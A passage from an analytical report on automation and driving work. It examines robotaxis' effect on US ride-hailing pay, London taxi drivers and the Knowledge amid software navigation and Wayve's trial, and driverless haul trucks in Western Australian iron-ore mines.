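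Part of the explanation is that hourly pay rose 7.3 percent nationally in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so driving for an app became better paid almost everywhere after the first two releases. San Francisco's 16 percent rise covers two years and probably includes some of that national increase.

Some drivers also leave, which can badly distort average pay. Truslow and Higgins point out that Gridwise's figures don't show how many people have stopped driving. Suppose a city has ten drivers. Five work full time and earn $12,000 a quarter, and five work occasionally and earn $2,000, for an average of $7,000. After robotaxis arrive, two of the occasional drivers quit and everyone else's pay falls by 5 percent. The average rises 12 percent to about $7,840, although nobody earns more and drivers as a group earn 10 percent less.

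Many drivers work only occasionally. Uber paid its 8.8 million drivers and couriers worldwide $20.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*. That averages about $2,360 each for the three months.

Drivers quitting can't explain the falling fees, though, because the fees are a share of each fare. Among the four cities with a known Waymo share in mid-2025, fees fell most in San Francisco, where that share was highest, and least in Los Angeles, where it was lowest. Phoenix and Austin were in between, but the one with the higher Waymo share had the smaller drop. Four cities are not much evidence, but the pattern makes economic sense. San Francisco riders can switch to Waymo if fares rise or waits get too long, so Uber and Lyft can't easily raise fares and must pay drivers enough to keep them on the road. That money has to come out of the platforms'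 own cut. If this is what happened, the first big loss from robotaxis in San Francisco was to the platforms' profit margins, and the drivers who stayed may have gained for a while.

### What drivers report

Drivers describe much larger losses. The Rideshare Guy, a website for ride-hailing drivers, interviewed several veteran drivers in Austin in 2025. Some said their earnings had fallen 30 to 40 percent in a year, and almost all of them pointed to Waymo's arrival. Gridwise reported a 5.3 percent fall in hourly earnings in the city. Both could be true, but a driver whose hourly pay fell 5.3 percent would have to work about 31 percent fewer hours to lose 35 percent of total income. More likely, the drivers who agreed to talk had done worse than average, perhaps because they worked in the central neighborhoods where Waymo's cars were.

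The dispute has since moved to Atlanta, where drivers held a rally in July 2026 and circulated a petition for the regulation of Waymo's cars, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). In August the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union told the city council that its members had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares. The union asked for a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport and a fee of 50 cents to a dollar on each robotaxi ride to fund job training and other help for drivers, according to Landymore's *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (2026).

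The union's Liza Ramsey said it had no hard data on the decline, only widespread complaints from members who share screenshots of their earnings in a group chat. Drivers are more likely to post after a bad week, so the screenshots can't show how the average driver is doing. Gridwise's data doesn't disprove the union's claim either. Hourly pay in Atlanta hadn't fallen by late 2025, but the union was speaking eight months later, and a driver who gets fewer hours of work can lose income at the same hourly rate.

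### What Uber and its allies say

Uber maintains that drivers have little to fear for now. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wants the company to be the marketplace where robotaxi makers find customers, and said it was on track to offer robotaxis in as many as 15 cities by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics. In August, robotaxis made up less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trips, The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reported. That figure is worldwide, and it excludes people who have left Uber for Waymo's own app, through which Waymo has found its riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

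Truslow and Higgins give the best argument for why human drivers will last. A robotaxi costs its owner money whether or not it is moving, so a company wants its cars busy nearly all day. But demand for rides jumps at rush hour, on weekend nights and when it rains, and a fleet big enough for those peaks would sit idle at other times. It is cheaper to own enough robotaxis for steady demand and let human drivers, who bring their own cars and log on when prices rise, cover the peaks. A study by Tunay Tunca of the University of Maryland and others, reported in WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026), also finds little near-term threat to drivers.

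The argument is sound, but it shows only that apps will need some drivers at some hours. Someone with another job could earn good money driving on Friday nights and in rainstorms, but a person who drives 50 hours a week earns much of their income during quiet hours, when robotaxis would replace drivers first.

Truslow and Higgins also argue that human drivers do better when they share an app with robotaxis. In the first Gridwise release, trips per hour rose in Austin and Phoenix, where riders could get a Waymo through Uber, and fell in Los Angeles and San Francisco, where they couldn't. That pattern had ended by late 2025, when trips per hour were falling faster than the national average in four of the five cities, including at least two of the three where Waymo had worked with Uber.

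A shared app also lets the platform decide who gets the best fares. Francisco Castro of UCLA, Jian Gao of Amazon and Sébastien Martin of Northwestern University studied what a profit-seeking platform would do, using a simulation of New York based on 1.1 million real trips. UCLA Anderson Review describes how it plays out:

1. The platform has already paid for its robotaxis, so it sends them the best fares.
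2. Drivers earn less, and they quit faster than the platform adds robotaxis.
3. Riders start to have trouble getting a car, especially away from the center.
4. The platform gives drivers priority again so that enough of them stay.
5. Once it has enough robotaxis, it stops using drivers.

In the simulation, 93 percent of riders got a car when there were 13,000 human drivers and no robotaxis, compared with 84 percent when there were 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers. Service dropped by about 5 percent in Times Square and 13 percent in Stapleton, on Staten Island.

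The 2026 bonuses look a little like the fourth step. If so, they probably won't last. But in San Francisco a competitor owned the robotaxis, so Uber couldn't choose which fares they got, and ordinary competition explains the bonuses there just as well. The simulation also covers only 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. on workdays, so it leaves out the evening and weekend peaks that Truslow and Higgins argue would keep human drivers in work.

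### How many drivers' work the rides represent

The number of rides gives a better sense of scale than Uber's half a percent. Waymo's record month in California, September 2026, came to about 357,000 rides a week, as Hubbard calculates. Suppose a driver completes $\tau$ trips an hour for $h$ hours a week. Suppose also that a share $n$ of the $R$ weekly robotaxi rides are new demand, meaning trips that nobody would have taken with a human driver. The rides then replace the work of

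$$D = \frac{R\,(1-n)}{\tau h}$$

drivers. At two trips an hour and 35 hours a week, with no new demand, this comes to 5,100 full-time drivers. Waymo's third-quarter mileage in California gives a similar answer, about 4,900 drivers at 15 miles per hour and the same weekly hours.

The result depends heavily on the trip rate and on new demand:

| Trips per hour | No new demand | 25% new | 50% new |
|---|---|---|---|
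| 1.5 | 6,800 | 5,100 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 5,100 | 3,825 | 2,550 |
| 3 | 3,400 | 2,550 | 1,700 |

The lowest trip rate is close to Gridwise's current national average. The highest is at the low end of the range in California's 2019 and 2020 data, in which drivers averaged 15 to 17 trips in a working day of four to five hours. The first two rows are probably more accurate because drivers everywhere now complete fewer trips per hour than they did a year or two ago, although cities as dense as San Francisco may still be above the national rate.

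New demand, including from people who would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves, is harder to measure, but data from San Francisco allow a rough check. Waymo had a fifth of the rides in its service area there. If it had created no new demand, drivers in that area would have had a fifth fewer trips. But in the year to July 2025, the share of time that San Francisco drivers spent with passengers fell by about as much as it did nationally. Waymo had won some of its share of rides before that year began, which partly explains why the drop wasn't larger in San Francisco. The rest of the explanation is either that many of the rides were new, or that drivers had cut their hours or moved to other neighborhoods.

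Counting in full-time drivers is also convenient, but it doesn't describe the workforce well. If the average driver works 12 hours a week, it takes about 15,000 people to provide the rides that 5,100 full-time drivers would. In practice, the loss would be spread across even more drivers, each losing a few fares a week.

By the same formula, Waymo's 200 or so cars in Atlanta would do the work of 480 full-time drivers if each gave 24 rides a day, about the most that its California cars give. The Atlanta union's fee would then raise between $0.9 million and $1.8 million a year, or roughly $1,800 to $3,700 for each of those drivers. That might cover a training course, but it wouldn't replace much lost income.

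### What it would take to isolate the effect of robotaxis

Gridwise says its analysis "can't separate the effect of AV service from other market factors." The simplest way to try would be to subtract the change elsewhere from the change in the robotaxi cities, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. For trips per hour in late 2025, this gives

$$-5.32 - (-2.56) = -2.76 \text{ percentage points.}$$

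That gap is the effect of robotaxis only if trips per hour would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both places, and there is no good reason to assume they would have. Waymo chose large, mostly warm cities with many ride-hailing customers, and a drop in tourism or an influx of new drivers in those cities could produce the same gap.

A convincing study would compare places that are alike except for robotaxis, such as cities that Waymo entered at different times or neighborhoods just inside and just outside its service area. It would follow the same drivers from before the robotaxis arrived, including those who later quit, and count their income from every app. Even then, drivers who moved outside the service area to avoid Waymo would lower pay there, making Waymo's effect look smaller than it was.

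The closest evidence so far comes from Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. Yu et al. collected more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their income there. Using difference-in-differences, they found that the robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9 percent in the short run. In a separate survey, drivers said they were working longer hours because of the robotaxis. If that is right, their hourly income fell by more than 10.9 percent. This is better evidence of causation than anything in Gridwise's releases, but it covers taxi drivers in only one city, and American ride-hailing drivers can more easily switch to delivering food or log off.

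No comparable study of an American city seems to exist yet, though Uber, Lyft and the tax authorities have the data for one.

### What Uber did to taxi drivers

In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) answered a similar question about the same occupation, which was how Uber's arrival affected American taxi and limousine drivers. They worked out when Uber entered each metropolitan area and linked self-employment tax returns from 2010 to 2016 with employers' wage records. This let them follow people who had been driving since before Uber came, see who stopped, and track what the others earned. Because they followed individuals, they wouldn't mistake the departure of low earners for a raise among those who stayed.

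After Uber or a similar service arrived, low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit, while high earners' likelihood of quitting changed little. Both groups lost income in cities that didn't cap the number of taxis. In cities that did, the losses were smaller or absent. Abraham and colleagues had suggested beforehand that demand might grow more in capped cities. Taxis there had usually been scarcer, so there may have been more unmet demand to share.

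Ride-hailing today is more like the uncapped taxi trade, because almost anyone with a suitable car can join. Based on this precedent, we would expect robotaxis to push out low-earning drivers first and reduce the income of many who stay. Average pay, such as San Francisco's quarterly figure, could rise while this happened.

The precedent may be too optimistic, though, because Uber needed drivers. The number of self-employed people in the taxi and limousine industry, which includes app drivers, rose from about 176,000 in 2010 to 480,000 in 2015. A taxi driver who was losing fares to Uber could start driving for Uber. A driver who loses fares to Waymo can only compete for a much smaller number of depot and support jobs there.

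Many of the newcomers weren't relying on the work. Those who started in 2016 made an average of only $2,110 from driving that year after expenses, and three-quarters also earned wages from a job. Losing some fares would hurt them less than it hurt taxi drivers. But people who had lost jobs elsewhere also turned to the apps, and Abraham and colleagues found them much more willing to drive for an app than to drive a taxi. If robotaxis reduce what app driving pays, people who lose jobs in other industries, including many who have never driven for a living, will have a worse fallback.

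## London's taxi drivers and the value of knowing the streets

London's black-cab drivers had spent years qualifying for the job, while the American taxi drivers who lost fares to Uber had usually qualified quickly. Before they could start work, the London drivers had to pass the Knowledge, an examination on the city's streets that dates from 1865. A phone can now do most of what the exam tests. London therefore shows what can happen to drivers when software takes over one of their skills but they still do the driving.

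### Learning 25,000 streets

Candidates for a taxi license have to learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station in central London. They start with 320 set routes and add 6,000 places that passengers might ask for, such as pubs, clubs and theaters, according to Transport for London (TfL, 2025), which licenses the city's drivers. They do most of the learning by riding around the city for months.

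The exams, called appearances, are oral and one-to-one. The examiner names two addresses anywhere in a 113-square-mile area. The candidate has to find the most direct legal route within seconds, without a map, and recite every street, junction and turn in order (National Geographic, 2014). A cabbie explains in Black Cab London's *Learning the Knowledge* that an A earns six points, a B four, a C three and a D none. He needed 27 appearances, which were 56 days apart at first, then 28, then 21.

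The average time to qualify fell from 5.25 years in 2020 to three years in 2025, partly because TfL shortened the wait between appearances. Sadiq Khan, the mayor, put the dropout rate at about 70 percent and said most dropouts leave early, according to TaxiPoint's *Around 70% of students training to become taxi drivers fail to complete*.

### What the training does to the brain

*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) provides the best evidence that the Knowledge is a real skill. Woollett and Maguire, neuroscientists at University College London, recruited 79 men who were starting the Knowledge and 31 men who weren't taking it. They scanned the men's brains and tested their memories, then did both again about three years later. By then 41 of the trainees had qualified, a higher rate than Khan's figure implies, perhaps because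 people who volunteer for a long study are unusually committed.

| | Qualified | Did not qualify | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men scanned twice | 39 | 20 | 31 |
| Training per week | 34.6 hours | 16.7 hours | none |
| Appearances | 15.6 | 2.6 | none |
| Gray matter in the rear of the hippocampus | increased | no change | no change |
| Judging distances between London landmarks | better than controls | better than controls | – |
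| Redrawing a complex figure after 30 minutes | worse than controls | same as controls | – |

The hippocampus is a part of the brain that people use for memory and navigation. At the start, the three groups did not differ significantly in IQ, memory or brain structure, so the men who qualified don't seem to have begun with a larger hippocampus. Learning the streets probably caused the growth. But the men chose how hard to study, and Woollett and Maguire accept that those who qualified may have had brains genetically more able to change.

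Successful trainees in the study put in 34.6 hours a week for 39 months, or roughly 5,800 hours in total. Those who gave up mostly cited time, money or family, and very few said there was too much to remember.

Some of the skill works outside London. Woollett and Maguire (2010) found in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* that London taxi drivers learned the layout of an unfamiliar town better than other people did. But they had more trouble fitting a new district into the London they already knew. Navigation software doesn't have this problem, because its developers can add a district by updating the map.

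### How software lowered the value of the Knowledge

Much of a driver's skill is tacit, but the Knowledge is something that candidates prove by saying it aloud. That made it one of the easiest parts of the job to put into a computer. Navigation software stores the road network as junctions joined by stretches of road, estimates a travel time $t_i$ for each stretch, and searches for the route with the lowest total:

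$$T = \sum_{i \in \text{route}} t_i$$

Navigation software can also update its travel times as traffic changes. A cabbie may know which streets usually jam at five o'clock, but not that a truck has just broken down three miles ahead.

No published trial seems to have timed Knowledge drivers against drivers who follow navigation software on the same trips. Racing a taxi against a private-hire car wouldn't isolate the effect of the Knowledge, because London's taxis can use many bus lanes that are closed to private-hire cars. According to TaxiPoint, TfL and the taxi trade maintain that the Knowledge still improves service, particularly when technology fails. That is plausible, but the benefit may not be worth much on an ordinary trip. If a cabbie saves two minutes, that is worth 50 pence to a passenger who values time at £15 an hour.

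The brain scans can't settle the matter either. They show that drivers learned something difficult, while passengers pay to arrive.

The law used to protect the skill. Only a taxi can pick up someone who hails it in the street. Customers have to book a private-hire car in advance, and its driver doesn't need the Knowledge. When booking meant phoning an office and waiting, hailing a cab was more convenient. Uber, which came to London in 2012, reduced booking to a few taps, and satellite navigation let its drivers find the way.

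The license counts below come from TfL's *Licensing information* (2025). Later figures come from TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* and *TfL grants 701 new private hire driver licences in a SINGLE WEEK* (both 2026).

| Date | Licensed taxi drivers | Licensed private-hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 24,914 | 59,191 |
| 2013/14 | 25,538 | 65,656 |
| 2016/17 | 24,487 | 117,712 |
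| 2019/20 | 22,337 | 111,766 |
| 2024/25 | 16,676 | 106,468 |
| 2026 | 15,938 (May) | 111,263 (July) |

Private-hire numbers rose 79 percent in the three years to 2016/17, but taxi numbers fell by only 4 percent. The small fall makes sense because drivers who had already passed the Knowledge had good reason to keep using it. The number of taxi drivers is now 38 percent below its 2013/14 level, and more than half of that fall came between 2019/20 and 2024/25, when the pandemic emptied central London and many drivers left.

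Apps only partly explain the decline. In a 2025 letter, the London Assembly Transport Committee, elected members who scrutinize the city's transport, also blamed slow policymaking. Since 2018, TfL has also required newly licensed taxis to be capable of running without emissions, which made them more expensive. Across England, taxis fell by 7 percent between 2024 and 2026 while private-hire cars rose by 13 percent, according to the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026). Cabbies outside London don't take the Knowledge, so they probably lost work because apps made hailing less useful rather than because navigation software replaced their knowledge of the streets.

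The Knowledge also has to pay for itself. If a trainee spends $H$ hours on it, could have earned $w$ an hour, and then drives for $N$ years, the license must raise annual income by at least

$$\Delta = \frac{wH}{N}$$

ignoring interest. With 5,800 hours and a made-up wage of £12, that is about £2,800 a year over a 25-year career. If robotaxis ended the career after five years, it would be nearly £14,000. The prospect of driverless cars could put people off the Knowledge well before any such car takes a fare.

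It hasn't done so yet. Applications rose from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first 11 months of 2025, though the shorter qualifying time may explain much of that. If the usual 70 percent drop out, the 742 applicants will produce about 220 drivers. The trade lost about 740 drivers in the 13 months to May 2026.

### Twelve cars with drivers in them

On September 3, 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in cars driven by Wayve's software. The service started with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers, according to *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026). On November 1, each car still had a licensed private-hire driver in the driver's seat, according to *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026).

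Waymo and Freenow, a Lyft-owned taxi app working with Baidu, also plan London services. *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) reports that by mid-October neither they nor Wayve had applied for permission to carry passengers without a driver.

The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) reports that the cars are arriving in a city with nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers. The first figure seems to leave out more than a thousand cabbies licensed only for the suburbs, and the second is now too low. By the latest counts, London has one Wayve car on Uber for every 10,600 licensed drivers. If Waymo's entire American fleet of about 4,000 cars operated in London and each car covered as many miles as it does now, the fleet would do the work of only about 8,800 full-time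 drivers.

Private-hire numbers are still growing, with a rise of about 6,200, or 6 percent, between the end of March and late July. Unless demand grows as fast, each driver will get fewer fares, so a fall in London drivers' earnings over the next year wouldn't by itself be evidence of competition from robotaxis.

Wayve's cars need a driver because TfL licensed them as ordinary private-hire vehicles, as Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains. Since May 15 companies have had another option under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The official guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes how a company can get a permit for a driverless taxi service in London:

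1. The company discusses its plans with TfL, including where the cars will operate and what they will do between rides.
2. The Vehicle Certification Agency tests whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, and in what operating domain.
3. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the service. DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* asks for plans covering safety, incidents, safeguarding and accessibility, among other things.
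4. The DVSA asks TfL for consent. TfL has six weeks to say yes or no, and must give written reasons for a refusal. If it doesn't reply, the law treats that as consent.
5. The DVSA consults the emergency services and the authorities that manage the roads, then decides whether to grant the permit.

TfL can block a service but can't attach conditions to the permit or withdraw it later. The rest of the Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027, and the Assembly's committee wants TfL to have the power to issue permits and limit fleet sizes by then.

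The government had promised driverless taxis in London by the spring of 2026. Popa says Wayve's cars still have a human in them because of the law, not the technology, but the law can't be the only reason, since companies could have applied for a permit. Kersley blames technical problems, infighting at TfL and city politics. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026), a longtime skeptic of the technology, describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently unable to tell whether a car that was parking was in its way. One stuck car proves little about the software, but many London streets are so narrow that a single stationary car blocks everyone behind it.

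### Whether passengers will pay for a person

Drivers argue that passengers want a person in the car who can push a wheelchair up a ramp, lift a suitcase, deal with trouble or just talk. The argument is strongest for disabled passengers. Every London taxi has to be wheelchair accessible, and the city's roughly 14,000 taxis make up about two-fifths of all the accessible taxis and private-hire cars in England. The driverless models on trial can't take wheelchairs, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), and the operators don't plan to have anyone on board to help.

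Many of these passengers would need a person's help even in an accessible car, but British law forbids taxi drivers from charging wheelchair users extra. If robotaxis took the easy fares that now help pay for accessible cabs, somebody else would have to pay for that help.

The evidence on passenger safety is mixed. The committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers who are assaulted, coerced or taken ill, whereas a driver could step in or drive to a hospital. But some women choose robotaxis to avoid being assaulted by a driver.

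In a YouGov poll for the committee, 42 percent of Londoners opposed robotaxis and 29 percent supported them. People worried mainly about safety and technical failure, not about losing a driver's help or company, so the poll supports the drivers' case less than it appears to. They may change their minds if the cars work well.

Riders' spending is better evidence of what they value. In the spring of 2025, the fare-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with less than $16 on Uber. Some Waymo riders were probably tourists trying a novelty, but many people were clearly willing to pay extra for a car with no driver. Since 2019, Uber has also let customers on some of its more expensive rides ask for a quiet driver.

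Price will matter more if robotaxis become cheaper than taxis with human drivers. By the earlier American figures for wages and support staff, removing the driver saves about $1.40 per paid mile, not counting the cost of the car. If all of that went into lower fares, a passenger on a three-mile trip would pay over $4 more for a human driver. Someone with three suitcases or a frail parent might well pay that, but a commuter who needs no help probably wouldn't, and there are far more trips like the commuter's.

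London passengers have already been able to choose between a black-cab driver who knew the streets and a private-hire driver who followed a phone, and enough of them chose the latter to support a private-hire workforce seven times the size of the taxi trade. Both kinds of car had a human driver, so this choice is little evidence of how much passengers value having one.

### Who relies on the work

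Navigation software harmed cabbies, but it also opened the trade to people who could never have spent 5,800 hours on the Knowledge. Someone who moved to London last year can't have learned its streets, and may have foreign qualifications that British employers don't recognize. With a phone, a suitable car and a private-hire license, that person can start earning without persuading an employer to hire them. Robotaxis could therefore hurt migrants more than most workers, because they threaten the jobs that navigation software made accessible.

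The number of migrants at risk is harder to estimate. TfL publishes figures on drivers' ethnicity, which is a poor guide to where they were born.

Drivers also value choosing their hours. Helen Chapman, TfL's director of licensing, advertises the black-cab trade by saying that "as your own boss, you choose where and when to work." A parent can drive between school runs, and a student can stop during exams. The fixed shifts at a robotaxi depot wouldn't allow either.

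The work is flexible but not well paid. The drivers' union IWGB says in its petition *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) that drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. Such low pay weakens the case that these are good jobs, but it also means many drivers would have little saved to live on while they retrained. The Assembly's committee wants TfL to seek funding for a "fair transition."

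Heidi Alexander, the transport minister, has said driverless vehicles will create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar objects that she didn't explain how. Even if she is right, 38,000 is about a third of the number of private-hire drivers in London alone.

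## Driverless haul trucks in Australian mines

In the iron-ore mines of the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, driverless trucks have taken over nearly all the work of haul-truck drivers. The trucks carry around 300 tonnes of rock at a time from the pit to a crusher or a waste dump. Each truck used to need a driver in the cab around the clock.

### From a few trucks to whole fleets

The mining company Rio Tinto launched its "Mine of the Future" program in 2008. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began selling its driverless haulage system the same year, according to Pitts in the trade magazine Skillings. iTnews' *Rio Tinto grows driverless truck fleet* reported that Rio's driverless trucks took more than four years to move their first 100 million tonnes, but only another year to move the next 50 million. After a decade, they hauled just over a quarter of Rio's ore and waste in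 the Pilbara, according to the trade site Mining Technology.

Rio's competitors followed. Fortescue began in 2012 and was the first company to use Caterpillar's driverless system on a commercial scale, according to Caterpillar (2026). BHP was still building up its fleet in 2020 but had Australia's largest by 2022. Hancock Iron Ore finished converting every truck at its Roy Hill mine in late 2025, and those trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

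The latest available counts come from different years. Rio's is from the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, BHP's and Fortescue's are from Mining Technology, and Roy Hill's is from Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*.

| Company | Driverless haul trucks | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto | over 360 (84% of its Pilbara fleet) | about 2024 |
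| BHP | 360 | July 2025 |
| Fortescue | 193 | 2022 |
| Hancock (Roy Hill) | 78 (the whole fleet) | late 2025 |

By August 2026 more than 90 percent of Rio's Pilbara trucks were driverless, according to Evans, which would be at least 385 trucks if the fleet was about the same size as before. But Mining Technology listed only 305 for Rio in July 2025, so these counts can be off by dozens. BHP's total may also include trucks at its coal mines in Queensland. Fortescue's total is almost certainly out of date, because the company has ordered 360 battery-electric driverless trucks for delivery between 2025 and 2030.

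China has since overtaken Australia by a wide margin. It had 69 driverless haul trucks in 2022, when Australia had 706. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 3,843 in China by July 2026, out of 5,684 worldwide, including trucks that have the equipment but may still have a driver. 央视网's *矿山生产向绿向智转型 无人驾驶矿卡海内外订单纷至沓来* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, gave a higher figure for China, with nearly 6,000 running in late June. A year earlier, Mining Technology had expected the world total to reach about 5,000 by the end of 2030. Australia is still the better place to study the effect on jobs, because its mines have used the trucks for much longer.

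### How a mine directs its trucks

In Rio's mines, a central computer system and a human controller decide where each truck goes. According to Rio Tinto's *Automation*, the system stores GPS courses for the haul roads and intersections, and tracks the position, speed and direction of every vehicle on them. A trip goes roughly like this:

1. The system sends the truck to a loading machine, and then to the place where it should dump its load.
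2. The truck follows the stored course, using GPS to stay on it.
3. Screens in nearby vehicles display a "permission line" along the stretch of road that the truck is about to take.
4. If the truck gets too close to another vehicle, it slows down or stops.
5. Lasers and radars at the front and rear check for anything the system doesn't know about. If a rock has fallen off the truck ahead, the next truck detects it and stops.

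People can drive among these trucks only if the system can locate their vehicles. At Greater Nammuldi, the Rio mine that the BBC visited, the driverless trucks work in a gated zone. A pickup needs high-accuracy GPS to enter, and its driver has to log on and wait for a controller to confirm by radio that the vehicle is visible. The system then draws a virtual bubble around the pickup, and the trucks keep clear of it. Every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the system. The mine's few remaining human-driven haul trucks work in a separate area.

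All this makes driving in a mine much easier than Waymo's left turn. Waymo's software has to estimate whether an oncoming driver will speed up, carry on or yield. The mine's system sets the driverless trucks' routes, and people nearby can look them up on a screen, so neither side has to guess or negotiate as much. The company also maintains the roads and trains everyone who uses them. Autor's idea of simplifying the surroundings applies even better to mines than to robotaxis.

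But simplifying a mine in this way takes a lot of equipment. At its South Flank mine, BHP planned to convert 41 haul trucks and about 180 other pieces of equipment, more than four for every truck, in five zones (Decena, 2022).

Mine trucks can also stop as a precaution with less risk than cars on a freeway. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of them stop because the road was rough. A car that stops for no good reason on a freeway can cause a serious crash, but the vehicles behind a mine truck belong to the same company and usually have enough warning to stop, so an unnecessary stop mainly reduces production.

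### What happened to the drivers

Rio has about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks. To compare that with human driving, suppose that mine workers do 12-hour shifts and work half the days of the year, a common pattern at mines that fly their staff in. Filling one post around the clock then takes

$$\frac{24}{12} \times \frac{1}{0.5} = 4 \text{ people,}$$

not counting cover for holidays and sickness. On that basis, 25 trucks would need 100 drivers but only four controllers. Rio's 360 driverless trucks would have needed about 1,440 drivers, and they need about 58 controllers. The mines also need people to look after the sensors, the radio network and the stored courses, so the overall saving in jobs is smaller than that.

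Rio says that nobody has lost a job because of automation, and that drivers became controllers, learned to operate excavators, loaders or bulldozers, or went to drive trucks at other sites. This may well be true, but the amount of driving work still fell sharply. In the late 2010s Rio planned to have about 130 driverless trucks, or 30 percent of its fleet, according to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*. That implies a fleet of about 430 trucks, as does the later figure of 360 driverless trucks, or 84 percent of the fleet. The number of trucks with drivers must therefore have dropped from about 300 to 70. At four drivers per truck, that is a loss of more than 900 driving jobs, and the fleet didn't grow to make up for them.

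Shane Roulstone of the Western Mine Workers Alliance, which represents workers in the Pilbara, told the BBC that opportunities to redeploy workers would eventually run short and jobs would be lost. Rio's figures support this for driving jobs. More than 90 percent of its fleet is automated, which leaves perhaps 40 trucks for its drivers to move to. The company could still find them other work if its mines expanded or enough people left each year.

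Forecasts and studies from outside the companies disagree about the effect on jobs. Australia's Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance projects that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10 percent by 2028, according to Evans. An article in Mining Magazine calls the net effect on mine work negligible because growing production has sustained demand for labor. It cites census data showing little change in the workforce and population of mining communities. But those data may miss much of what happened in the Pilbara, where many workers fly in. Nobody lives permanently at the Greater Nammuldi mine, so if a driver from Perth loses a job at the mine, the population of the nearest mining town stays the same.

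Neither Rio nor BHP seems to publish how many drivers it has retrained or what they now earn. BHP has spent about A$300 million on two training centers, but it set them up partly to recruit people who had never worked in mining. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, elsewhere in Western Australia, many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise machines from a control room. Newmont has acknowledged that some employees left rather than retrain, which a company can count as voluntary departures.

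Rio's controllers work in Perth, about 930 miles south of the mines. Some like the change. Jess Cowie, who used to operate a drill by hand and now directs driverless ones, told the BBC that she is still drilling, but no longer has to put up with dust and noise or leave her family to do it. But the change also moves jobs far from people who live in the Pilbara. This especially affects Aboriginal workers, because truck driving has been one of the main ways into mining for people without formal qualifications. There don't seem to be public figures on how many Aboriginal or other local drivers automation has affected, so the size of this loss is unknown.

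### Productivity and collisions

Rio estimated that each of its driverless trucks ran 700 hours more in 2018 than a conventional truck, at 15 percent lower cost. Almost two extra hours a day is plausible because a driverless truck doesn't stop for breaks or shift changes. Matthew Holcz, then in charge of Rio's Pilbara mines, later put the productivity gain at about 15 percent. Fortescue claims 30 percent, according to Mining Technology. A 15 percent gain would let a mine move the same amount of rock with 13 percent fewer trucks, which could also mean less work for mechanics.

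These are company figures, and the companies may not be measuring the same thing. *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026), a report in China's *Economic Daily* (经济日报), cites a coal mine in Inner Mongolia that says its 260 driverless trucks are only about as efficient as trucks with human drivers. If that means output per hour, the mine could still gain by running the trucks for more hours.

The safety benefits have independent support. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a white paper written mainly at the University of Queensland, reports "demonstrable reductions in collision risks" from driverless trucks at surface mines. With no driver, there is also nobody in the cab to get hurt.

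Driverless trucks still have collisions. In 2014, a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine collided with a water cart whose human driver had turned across its path. In 2019, one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine ran into a parked truck at low speed, and Fortescue said the automated system had not failed. Mining companies don't seem to publish crashes per mile as Waymo does, so outsiders can't calculate how much safer the trucks are.

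Robin Burgess-Limerick, the white paper's lead author, has also analyzed incidents that mines reported to regulators. He told the BBC that staff in the field had sometimes lost track of what was happening around them, and that better screens might have prevented this. He also warned that controllers can have too much to do, and that people who trust the trucks to stop may start taking risks around them.

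Wet roads are another problem, because some trucks have lost traction on them. A vehicle traveling at speed $v$ that takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. One Chinese manufacturer told 央视网 that its system can recognize a rock four inches across from 40 meters away. Suppose a truck is going 25 miles per hour, or about 11 meters per second, and takes half a second to react. If it can brake at 2 meters per second squared, it stops in 36 meters, just short of the rock. If a wet surface cuts the braking in half, it needs 66 meters and hits the rock. A mine can avoid this by slowing all its trucks down or stopping work when it rains. But mines also wet the roads themselves to keep the dust down, so Burgess-Limerick wants trucks to get better at detecting moisture.

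### How far the method can spread

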